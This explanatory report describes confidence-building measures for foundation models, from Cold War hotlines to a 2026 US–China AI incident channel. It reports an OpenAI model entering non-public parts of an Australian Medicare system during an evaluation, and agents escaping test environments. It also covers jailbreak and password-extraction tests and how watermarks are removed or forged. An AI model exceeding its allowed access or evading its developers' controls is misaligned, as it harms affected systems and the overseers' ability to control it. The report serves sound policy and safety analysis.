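# The 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop on confidence-building measures for AI

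## What did the workshop propose, and what are confidence-building measures?

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, usually voluntary, that rivals take to avoid misreading one another, such as setting up a hotline between two capitals or giving advance notice of a military exercise. Diplomats developed them during the Cold War. OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted a workshop to adapt CBMs to foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be tailored to many tasks. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the workshop's proposals that August in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*.

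The proceedings have 23 named authors at ten institutions. Four are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. The others are the University of California, Berkeley, its Risk and Security Lab (which the author list counts separately), and four research groups: the Center for a New American Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for Security and Technology. Ten authors worked for a company, five of them for OpenAI. The list is an imperfect guide to who took part, because some participants chose to stay anonymous and no author gave a government affiliation, although people from government participated. The list includes no Chinese or Russian institution, even though the proposals are meant to calm relations between rivals.

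The workshop mixed presentations with breakout groups in which participants designed possible measures. Those listed as authors contributed in ways ranging from sharing ideas at the workshop to writing or editing the text. The authors state that their claims "do not represent the views of any author's organization", so a company's name on the front page does not commit it to anything.

### How a confidence-building measure works

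States cannot see one another's capabilities or intentions clearly. Suppose one state moves 40,000 troops towards a border for an exercise. Its neighbour has to guess whether the exercise is cover for an attack. If it wrongly assumes that it isn't, it may lose the war in the first days. It could mobilise to be safe, but the first state would then have to guess whether that mobilisation was preparation for an attack. The result is inadvertent escalation, in which a crisis grows worse through error or misreading, though no side wanted it to.

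Advance notice breaks this chain early, because the neighbour knows the dates and numbers beforehand and can compare them with what its own scouts and satellites observe. Once states routinely announce exercises, a large unannounced movement also serves as a warning.

Shoker and colleagues say misperception played a prominent causal role in both world wars, in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and in more recent wars in Iraq and Syria. They also point to airliners that militaries shot down by mistake and to false alarms that nearly led to nuclear exchange. The case for CBMs holds even if one disputes most of the wars on that list, because the airliners and false alarms are enough to show that some dangerous crises result from error.

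The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, defines CBMs as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation" and to lower tension and build trust between countries. A state can adopt one alone, with a single rival or as part of a large group. The parties do not have to be equally strong, or even to agree about what threatens them. They do have to share a wish to avoid escalation. (Shoker and colleagues ask for somewhat more in the case of hotlines, which they think may need common values about the risks of foundation models.)

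### From the hotline to the Vienna Document

The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954, but little came of the idea until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed that leaders needed a way to contact each other quickly. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to link their capitals. According to the US State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the link was a teletype circuit that ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio route through Tangier as backup. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to keep Moscow from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

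In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships were bumping into each other at sea, and ships and aircraft on both sides were making threatening moves. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 barred the two navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships or shining lights at their bridges. It also required them to use standard signals when manoeuvring close by and, generally, to give three to five days' warning of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft. The parties met every year to review how it was working. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either navy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the US Navy secretary John Lehman as saying in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from their earlier level.

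That is one official's remark, unsupported by figures. Zhang, a historian of international relations at Wuhan University, is less positive. Drawing on the American negotiating records, Zhang argues that both governments wanted to reduce incidents in whatever way best suited their other strategic and tactical aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". The two accounts are compatible. A CBM is not meant to end a rivalry, and the navies could collide less often while the rivalry continued as before.

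The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, as Puscas (2024) recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The 35 participating states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The promise was political and had no legal force, states could choose whether to invite observers, and on Soviet soil the measures applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders.

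The Stockholm Document of 1986 was much more demanding. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, notice rose to 42 days and the threshold fell to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. States had to invite observers to activities above 17,000 troops and could not hold one above 40,000 without announcing it a year ahead. The zone now extended to the Urals. The document also added verification, meaning independent checks that a party is doing what it promised. Other states could inspect from the ground or the air, and the host had no right to refuse. The Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

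Four years later the Vienna Document added a yearly exchange of data on forces and major weapons, a communications system and a procedure for reducing tensions after unusual military activity. States could revise it without ratification because it was not a treaty, and they did so three times by 1999, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki process.

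This is good evidence that a CBM can start small and become stricter. Getting from Helsinki to Stockholm took eleven years, though, and the agreement on inspection came only after the Soviet Union changed its position in the late summer of 1986. The Vienna Document also fell out of date, despite its loose legal form. After 1999, governments lacked the political will to revise it for more than a decade, and the thresholds, which negotiators had set with Cold War armies in mind, became too high to cover much military activity. The troop deployments before the August 2008 war in Georgia did not oblige anyone to invite observers.

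Douglas (2025), in *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security*, reports that Russia suspended inspections in January 2022, citing the Covid-19 pandemic, a month before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the German Federal Foreign Office's account, Russia abandoned the Vienna Document that March. Other states stopped sending their military data to Russia and Belarus, though inspections and visits still take place every week elsewhere in the region. Douglas points out that nobody designed these rules to prevent wars of aggression. That seems right, and it limits the whole approach, because a CBM can help a government that is about to misread its neighbour but can do very little about one that has already decided to attack.

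### From military AI to foundation models

Several researchers had proposed CBMs for AI before the workshop, mostly with armed forces in mind. In 2020, Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney considered their role in military applications. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for air and sea, that clearly resembled the naval agreement of 1972. It would reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer how far humans had intended a machine's behaviour. Alexa Wehsener, Andrew Reddie and Leah Walker, who co-wrote the workshop's proceedings, had already written with Philip Reiner about CBMs for AI in nuclear command and control.

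Shoker and colleagues divide the dangers of AI into three kinds, which they take from Horowitz and Kahn's *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures* (2021). Accidents occur when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation occurs when leaders or operators use a system badly and make a tense situation worse. Unintentional conflict occurs when unpredictable algorithms leave states unable to signal clearly to their adversaries. Shoker and colleagues also cite Puscas's 2022 framing paper for UNIDIR when they describe AI as a general-purpose "enabling technology" rather than a military technology in itself.

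In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary with the same title as the proceedings, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) hope that the workshop widened the subject from AI inside military systems to the risks of broad AI adoption by both civilians and soldiers. They also wanted measures specific to foundation models, whereas earlier work had tended to name general areas for cooperation. The participants concentrated on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons and escalation through misperception, and the authors left out cyber risks.

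The larger novelty is arguably the role of companies. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* describes the traditional kind as procedures "involving national defence organizations". That made sense in 1963, when the governments connected by the hotline also controlled the missiles. But most developers of foundation models are private, and participants warned that policymakers may not know what capabilities exist within their own borders. Officials who don't know this have little to offer a worried counterpart. Shoker and colleagues therefore let either AI companies or governments carry out the measures, though it is unclear whether a company's word would reassure a rival state.

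### The case for not waiting for a treaty

Shoker and colleagues present CBMs as a complement to UN negotiations and give mostly practical reasons for using them. Negotiating takes time and money, and a CBM can go ahead with fewer parties. Because CBMs are often voluntary, a government reluctant to stake its full credibility on a treaty can still take part. The parties can drop a measure, or alter it when the technology changes. A small measure can also grow into a formal rule later, which helps when the parties start with little trust.

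They also doubt that weapons law fits the technology. Negotiators under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deal with things the forum has identified as weapons, and a model that produces text or images is not obviously one. Such a model can still affect a war. In March 2022, a deepfake of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling soldiers to surrender circulated widely on social media.

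Developers often learn what a foundation model can do only after they have trained it, through safety tests and red teaming (deliberately probing a system for dangerous abilities or weaknesses). A treaty that lists forbidden capabilities would therefore need to cover some that the developers themselves have not found yet. Parties can instead develop a confidence-building measure gradually, making it more specific as they learn more.

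Shoker and colleagues also argue that performance and safety are separate lines of research, so a company can publish its safety tests, or its methods for tracing AI-made content, without helping competitors build a stronger model, and several already do. This is plausible for much safety work, but the separation is less clear for red teaming. They write that red teaming a foundation model often means discovering what it is capable of. A state might want to keep that information from its rivals.

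CBMs are easy to join, which also makes them easy to leave. Russia began its retreat from the Vienna Document by citing only the pandemic. Puscas reports that, according to UNIDIR's specialists on other technologies, states met stern political reactions when they abruptly dropped voluntary practices that had lasted for decades, so an expectation of compliance does seem to form. But if that expectation comes from long habit, measures for foundation models started without it.

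### The measures and their categories

The abstract of the proceedings counts six measures and the introduction lists seven. The difference is only that the abstract treats red teaming and table-top exercises as one item. Separately, they are:

- crisis hotlines, through which rival governments could ask who or what caused an escalation;
- incident sharing, or telling other companies or governments about failures, misuse and near misses of AI systems;
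- model, transparency and system cards, in which a developer states intended uses, limits and test results;
- content provenance and watermarks, meaning records of where a file came from and how someone edited it, and hidden signals that let software recognise AI output;
- collaborative red teaming, in which several parties probe a model together;
- table-top exercises, where participants talk through their response to an imagined crisis;
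- dataset and evaluation sharing, for instance of material that helps companies train and test models to refuse dangerous requests.

In the body of the paper, Shoker and colleagues also suggest that states could publish their procedures for testing and approving AI-enabled systems, or at least name the officials responsible for approval. Neither count includes this idea.

They group the seven measures into four categories and warn that many fit more than one. Hotlines and incident sharing come under communication and coordination, cards and provenance under transparency, and the last three measures under cooperation and integration. The fourth category, observation and verification, is thin. The passage on it covers arms-control treaties and American export controls on computer chips, but none of the seven measures comes from this category.

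Shoker and colleagues say they drew their categories from the UN's list, but they kept only three of UNODA's five. They added transparency and omitted both training and education and military constraints. Omitting training hardly matters, since they note that table-top exercises could count as training. Omitting constraints matters more, because none of the seven measures limits what anyone may build or deploy. UNODA's examples of constraints include limits on exercises, on types and numbers of weapons, and on where troops may be stationed, and Stockholm's rule on exercises above 40,000 troops was a similar constraint. Shoker and colleagues explain that states might balk at such limits because they seldom restrict their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. Puscas likewise finds that states in multilateral talks have promoted constraints less often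 than transparency or cooperation.

The authors considered some measures more feasible than others, and they did not work out how to put them into practice. In September 2023, Reddie and colleagues wrote that each measure still needed a timeline for adoption, a division of roles between the public and private sectors, and staff with clear authority to run it.

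## Could hotlines and incident sharing prevent a crisis between rival states?

Hotlines and incident sharing both need people with the authority to call or send a report, and those people need reliable information to pass on. AI makes that information harder to get. When one state's ship fires, or its software breaks into a foreign network, the other state wants to know who decided to do it and whether it was intentional. Militaries often use AI to support human decisions, so even the state responsible may struggle to separate what its operators did from what the machine did.

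### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. Shoker and colleagues use the case because the ship carried Aegis, then the world's most sophisticated anti-aircraft system, and because both the system and people contributed to the mistake. By their account, Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the ship's commander was too aggressive in a tense situation that was easy to misread. The commander of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but he kept his view to himself because he thought Aegis could identify aircraft better than he could. Aegis eventually identified the plane as civilian, but the operators relied on its first identification.

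The Pentagon's formal investigation that summer blamed the machine much less. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data under stress. Iran's government maintained that the Americans had fired on purpose. If people who can study the ship's records still disagree about how much the machine was to blame, a hostile government without those records will probably assume the attack was deliberate. Newer AI adds to the difficulty because it speeds up targeting and is harder to inspect.

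In a case like this, a hotline is useful after the incident, when the other government is deciding how to respond. It would not have saved the passengers, who were in the air for only about seven minutes.

### What a hotline call can clarify, and why it can fail

Suppose one state's armed drone fires on another state's patrol boat. The second state's defence minister calls the first state and asks whether anyone ordered the attack. The first state might answer that an operator made a mistake, or that the drone did something nobody intended. It might add that it has grounded every drone of that type, which the second state can use its own radar to help check. The minister can also say what the second state would treat as an act of war, so that the first state knows what to avoid over the next few hours. Shoker and colleagues want hotlines to make such red lines clear before anyone crosses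 them.

A hotline call can go wrong even if both sides want it to work. The first state may need days to go through the drone's logs, so it may not know what happened in the first hour. A government might also blame the machine after a deliberate attack, and nobody can check that claim over the phone. The caller may not even be sure who is speaking. Shoker and colleagues expected deepfakes that could hold a live conversation with natural pauses, and a hotline that relied on a familiar voice would be an obvious target. They also worried that, in a world with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two.

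A hotline doesn't help if the other side refuses to answer. In February 2023, a Chinese spy balloon drifted across the United States, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Chinese counterparts on an existing hotline. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), refused to take the call. Shoker and colleagues report several of researchers' explanations from the time. Some said that the PLA sees confidence-building measures and transparency as "disadvantageous", and as a way of normalising "increasingly brazen behavior". Another researcher contrasted American military norms, which prize avoiding escalation, with a Chinese system in which "the impulse is to not be blamed for a mistake" and officers don't want to be the ones who bring the message to their leaders.

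These explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is that individual officers fear blame, a line to someone whose job is to answer it might help. If the PLA thinks hotlines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate near China, a better line won't help.

Shoker and colleagues think a hotline may need common values as well as a mutual belief that CBMs reduce unwanted escalation. The requirement for common values may be too strict. Washington and Moscow shared few values, but their hotline still helped them in 1967. They did share a fear of one specific outcome, nuclear war. It's less clear that the United States and China have an equally specific fear about AI.

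### Sharing incidents before there is a crisis

Incident sharing is slower than a hotline and happens mostly in calm periods. In aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, organisations report accidents and near misses so that others can fix the same fault before it hurts anyone. Shoker and colleagues give a naval example. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship off Singapore, killing ten sailors. The navy had installed touchscreen controls, and the crew were confused about the settings. The US National Transportation Safety Board published a report, which any other navy with touchscreens on its bridges could read.

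Incident sharing could also make hotlines more useful between rivals. A government that has already heard about a type of failure from several sources has more reason to believe a hotline caller who blames that failure for an attack.

The workshop's participants saw computer emergency response teams (CERTs) as a model. These usually national bodies collect reports of cyber incidents, warn others who may be vulnerable and help coordinate the response. An AI version could collect reports from several countries, although Shoker and colleagues note that some sharing could be as simple as an informal meeting between companies.

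In 2023, public databases of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, relied mainly on journalism. One entry concerned a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which reportedly caused a dip in the stock market. Journalists can find an event like that, but they are much less likely to hear about a near miss inside a company or a military command. Participants therefore suggested a separate database for international security incidents caused by foundation models, possibly focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour.

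They left three questions open.

- **What counts as an incident?** Shoker and colleagues suggest separating dangerous new capabilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. They don't say how serious either would have to be.
- **Why would anyone report?** Participants proposed that states which accept monitoring could get access to shared testing facilities, and later to data and subsidies. The authors concede that this may not tempt countries that already have plenty of data, such as the United States and China.
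- **How can reports be accurate and still protect trade secrets and users' privacy?** Other industries use anonymous data, encryption, non-disclosure agreements, audits and trusted third parties. A third party needs funding, and enough staff to handle reports and keep the database accurate.

Incentives look like the hardest of these problems to fix, because reporting a dangerous failure also shows rivals where one is weak. Anonymity helps less than it does in aviation, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and a rival could often guess which one a report was about.

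Table-top exercises let people rehearse both measures. The organisers might tell participants that an AI agent from one country has been found in the computer systems of another country's power company, then ask who would call whom and what they would say. Participants may discover, before a real crisis, that two ministries each expect the other to answer. They also learn about each other's emergency procedures. Rival states can hold these exercises through "track 2" talks, in which academics and former officials meet unofficially.

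Shoker and colleagues suggest adding foundation models to Locked Shields, a yearly cyber exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre. Over 2,000 experts from 32 countries took part in 2022. Adding them would be good practice for allies, but American and Chinese officials are unlikely to rehearse together at a NATO event. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which Shoker and colleagues propose as host for a related exercise, seems more promising. They acknowledge that even simulations are difficult to organise when trust is low.

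### The US–China channel of 2026

The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel that has features of a hotline and incident sharing. It resembles what the workshop proposed, though that doesn't show the workshop influenced it. In September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that American officials at the meeting proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

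The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that China's State Council published almost the same wording a day later but used the term "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the American text does not define an incident. It also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

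Another promise from the same summit may matter as much. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The call that went unanswered in 2023 was a military one, and a new civilian channel for AI incidents wouldn't necessarily make the PLA more willing to answer.

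In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the two sides still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

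The meeting in Shenzhen on 18–19 November does not appear to have settled any of this. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main result Bessent described afterwards was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention the incident channel in the remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials may have made progress in private, and the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

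If both sides kept the agreement on human involvement, it would help with the problem of intent, because a state could no longer plausibly blame a machine for a major attack. But Bessent spoke of "major" operations, and many dangerous incidents start small. Human involvement also doesn't rule out mistakes, since people were involved in the decision to fire on Flight 655.

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are best understood as CBMs rather than arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they come with no enforcement or verification. That seems right, so the channel can fairly be judged by whether it makes a misreading less likely. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. This could make it hard to agree on a threshold, because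 Beijing might regard an American chatbot that spreads banned political material as a serious incident, while Washington almost certainly wouldn't.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

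### What companies must report

Governments can only share what they know, and companies hold most of the relevant facts. Several laws passed since the workshop require companies to report some incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

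California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Most cases require that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm, although some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls also count. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours but was not due to take effect until January 2027.

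Companies also share some information voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is close to what the workshop's participants had in mind for sharing between companies. But all four founders are American, so the agreement does little to inform a rival state.

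### Who would have had to tell whom?

Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. One of OpenAI's cases shows how hotlines and incident sharing would work. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model accessed records tied to individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes.

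Under the workshop's scheme, OpenAI would have told other developers, or an AI version of a CERT, which could then have warned Australia. The event is the kind of unexpected model behaviour that participants wanted in their database. But the participants set no reporting deadline and did not settle what counts as an incident, so OpenAI could have waited a week or a year to report it.

Current law might not have required a report. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so SB 53 probably did not apply, unless the model also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. New York's law was not yet in effect. Whether EU law required a report is less clear. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that this was an internal exercise, and a regulator could reply that the model reached a real government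 service. Even if the Act applied, entering a statistics service without reaching patient records may not count as a serious incident. If it did, the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches appears to be the closest fit.

Even a report under one of these laws would have gone to a regulator in Europe or the United States. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify a foreign government that the developer's model has entered its system.

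The US–China channel did not exist in June, and it would not have covered an Australian system anyway. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese analysts would have had to decide whether an intrusion they could trace to an American company was espionage. An early American alert could be very valuable in such a case. To send one, Washington would first have to hear about the intrusion from OpenAI, and SB 53 directs reports to a state office in California. A federal official would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough for an alert, using a threshold that neither government has published.

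An alert would also need to arrive quickly. The Medicare intrusion happened in June, and ChinaTechNews and other outlets covered it in late September. If an alert to Beijing took three months, Chinese officials would probably have decided long before then what the intrusion meant.

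## Can AI companies' disclosures and joint tests reassure rival governments?

An incident alert reaches a rival government only after something has gone wrong. System cards, content provenance, joint red teaming and shared datasets would give it information earlier. But most of that information would come from companies in the other country, so the government would have to decide how much of it to believe.

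### System cards

System cards describe a system's uses, limits and test results, much like the documents that are standard for aircraft and medicines. Readers don't need access to the model, so Shoker and colleagues think a card can disclose the system's capabilities without revealing research details that would let someone reverse-engineer it.

Suppose a military uses a foundation model to summarise surveillance reports. The model may add a plausible but false detail, such as a second column of tanks, and an analyst under time pressure may not notice. It may also work less well in some languages, and an adversary could hide text in the source material that changes the summary. If the military reacted to something that wasn't there, a neighbouring government that had read about these weaknesses in the model's card would at least consider that the reaction might be a mistake.

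Shoker and colleagues want cards for military systems to cover the people as well as the machine, including operators' tendency to rely too much on the machine. Their example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. In 2021 a UN Security Council report described its use in Libya as a case of a lethal autonomous weapon deployed in a violent conflict. Security specialists argued over the description, which showed how hard it is for outsiders to distinguish a drone's own actions from its operators' decisions. A card listing the functions that run without an operator would have helped, but it probably wouldn't have settled the argument. A drone that can choose its own targets may also be able to attack on a human's order, and outsiders would need its logs to know which happened.

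A rival also has little means of checking a card. Cards often describe the base model, which most companies don't give outsiders. The public usually gets a version trained further on human feedback, which tends to be safer, so testers can't use it to reproduce those results. Shoker and colleagues point out that adversaries may have several reasons to exaggerate or understate what their base models can do. A government might, for example, overstate a system's accuracy to deter an attack, or play down a model's hacking ability so that nobody prepares for it.

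A model card can also stop matching the system in use. Someone trained an open model called GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan, and the result appeared on Hugging Face with a model card. Hugging Face restricted access and eventually removed the model. A military could secretly retrain an open model on its own data, and the original developer's card would then describe a different system.

Outside evaluators could make published results more believable, and the leading companies say they want them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant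 control over what evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said that the information they want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which can lead to redactions. The companies also choose who evaluates them. A foreign government that reads a redacted report can't tell whether the missing lines describe a training method or a dangerous ability.

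The procedures that Shoker and colleagues suggest publishing for military systems could include minimum performance standards, or just a list of the capabilities that need extra approval. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, already provides some of this clarity, though it doesn't satisfy all advocates. Procedures reveal less than a card does, but they are less reassuring because officials can ignore them without anyone abroad noticing.

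Some workshop participants worried about too much transparency. States often hold back from escalating because they doubt their own intelligence about an adversary, and better information could remove that doubt. If machine learning made submarines easy to find, a country could no longer count on them to survive a first strike and retaliate. This seems a better argument against some kinds of surveillance than against system cards. Shoker and colleagues still think accurate information generally favours stability.

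### Provenance records and watermarks

System cards don't help an official who has just received an alarming video and needs to know whether it is real. Shoker and colleagues worry about single fakes and also about "compositional" deepfakes, series of fakes released between real events to create a believable false history. A foreign ministry might doubt one faked border clash but believe five spread over two months and mixed in with real clashes.

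The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Intel, Sony and the BBC, writes technical standards for recording where a file came from. A C2PA record can name the AI model and version that made a picture and list later edits. The software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it together with the record, using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and if someone has altered the picture since it was signed, the fingerprint no longer matches. However, the record is easy to lose, for example by taking a screenshot, and a missing record proves little because many genuine files never had one.

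A watermark is part of the content itself. To watermark text, a model includes some unlikely sequences of tokens (words and word fragments). Readers don't notice the pattern, but detection software can find it and may be able to trace the text to a particular model. C2PA calls watermarks a "soft" binding because they are easier to undermine than cryptographic, "hard" bindings.

Attackers can defeat watermarks in several ways. Rewording a text, which another AI model can do, can break up the watermark's pattern. Saving an image as a JPEG, a common compressed format, removes some watermarks. Attackers can also work out the hidden signal and add it to authentic material. In a crisis, this kind of forgery may be worse than removal. A government accused of an atrocity could put an AI watermark on copies of the genuine footage and then dismiss it as fake. Shoker and colleagues therefore want red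 teams to attack provenance tools frequently.

They also expected resistance to adoption. Small developers may not be able to afford the technology, and AI companies may fear annoying customers. States may not want it at all because, as in cyber operations, they often prefer tools that are hard to trace. Deniability lets them harm a rival while staying below the threshold of war.

Probably the most practical idea in the proceedings is that a state can commit to marking its own diplomatic and security material even if nobody else does. If a foreign ministry signed every official video for a year, an unsigned clip of the minister announcing a mobilisation would immediately look suspicious. The scheme needs no agreement with a rival and doesn't depend on AI developers. However, it can't help authenticate leaked or secretly filmed recordings, because the ministry would never have signed them.

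Marking AI content has had public and political support since at least 2023. In a Vox Media survey that year, 78 percent of American adults said that developers and publishers should clearly disclose AI-generated media, and AI companies promised the White House that they would work on provenance and watermarks for images and audio. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) noted that watermarks were gaining support as a potential legal requirement, citing the EU's AI Act. But a labelling law mostly affects companies that sell to the public, and an intelligence agency that wants to forge a video can run its own model without a watermark.

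### Testing models together

Since outsiders can't verify a card's claims by reading it, Shoker and colleagues want several parties to red-team models together, which would let a rival's experts see the results for themselves. Participants need little background in machine learning, because the aim is often to discover what a model can do, and a chemist or diplomat can try that by typing questions.

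The proceedings give two precedents for joint tests. In May 2023 the Biden administration announced that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would take part in a public evaluation of their models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The organisers wanted to find out whether the models met the administration's principles for AI and its framework for managing AI risk. The other is Locked Shields, a NATO-affiliated cyber exercise in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends. DEF CON involved companies and the public in one country, and Locked Shields is mainly for allies, so neither is much like a test between hostile states.

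In 2025, two commercial rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further by running their internal safety tests on each other's public models and publishing the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, the online interface that lets outside software use a model. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

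The Claude models did best at following a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's requests. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and the testers tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were generally better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements.

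Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarised both companies' findings. No model appeared to be seriously misaligned, and o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, and some of their answers included detailed instructions for making drugs.

It is a good sign that competitors could test each other's models without handing them over, and each had a commercial reason to look hard for the other's faults. But a foreign official who saw only the headline scores could easily have read too much into them. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by the software that graded the answers. Some of the prompts OpenAI gave Claude came from red-teamers who had searched for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, so the tests may have missed other weaknesses in Claude. OpenAI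 also warned that the tests did not estimate how likely bad behaviour was in the real world.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese-language summary of that report, the agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. It would have covered only models already on the market. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, also say the companies nearly reached a deal. Even if they had signed it, rival governments would have learned nothing about unreleased models, which may well worry them most.

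Governments have also run joint tests. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial of one foundation model in November 2024 to show that international testing could work. A later exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, in several languages. Participants included the European Commission and government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea.

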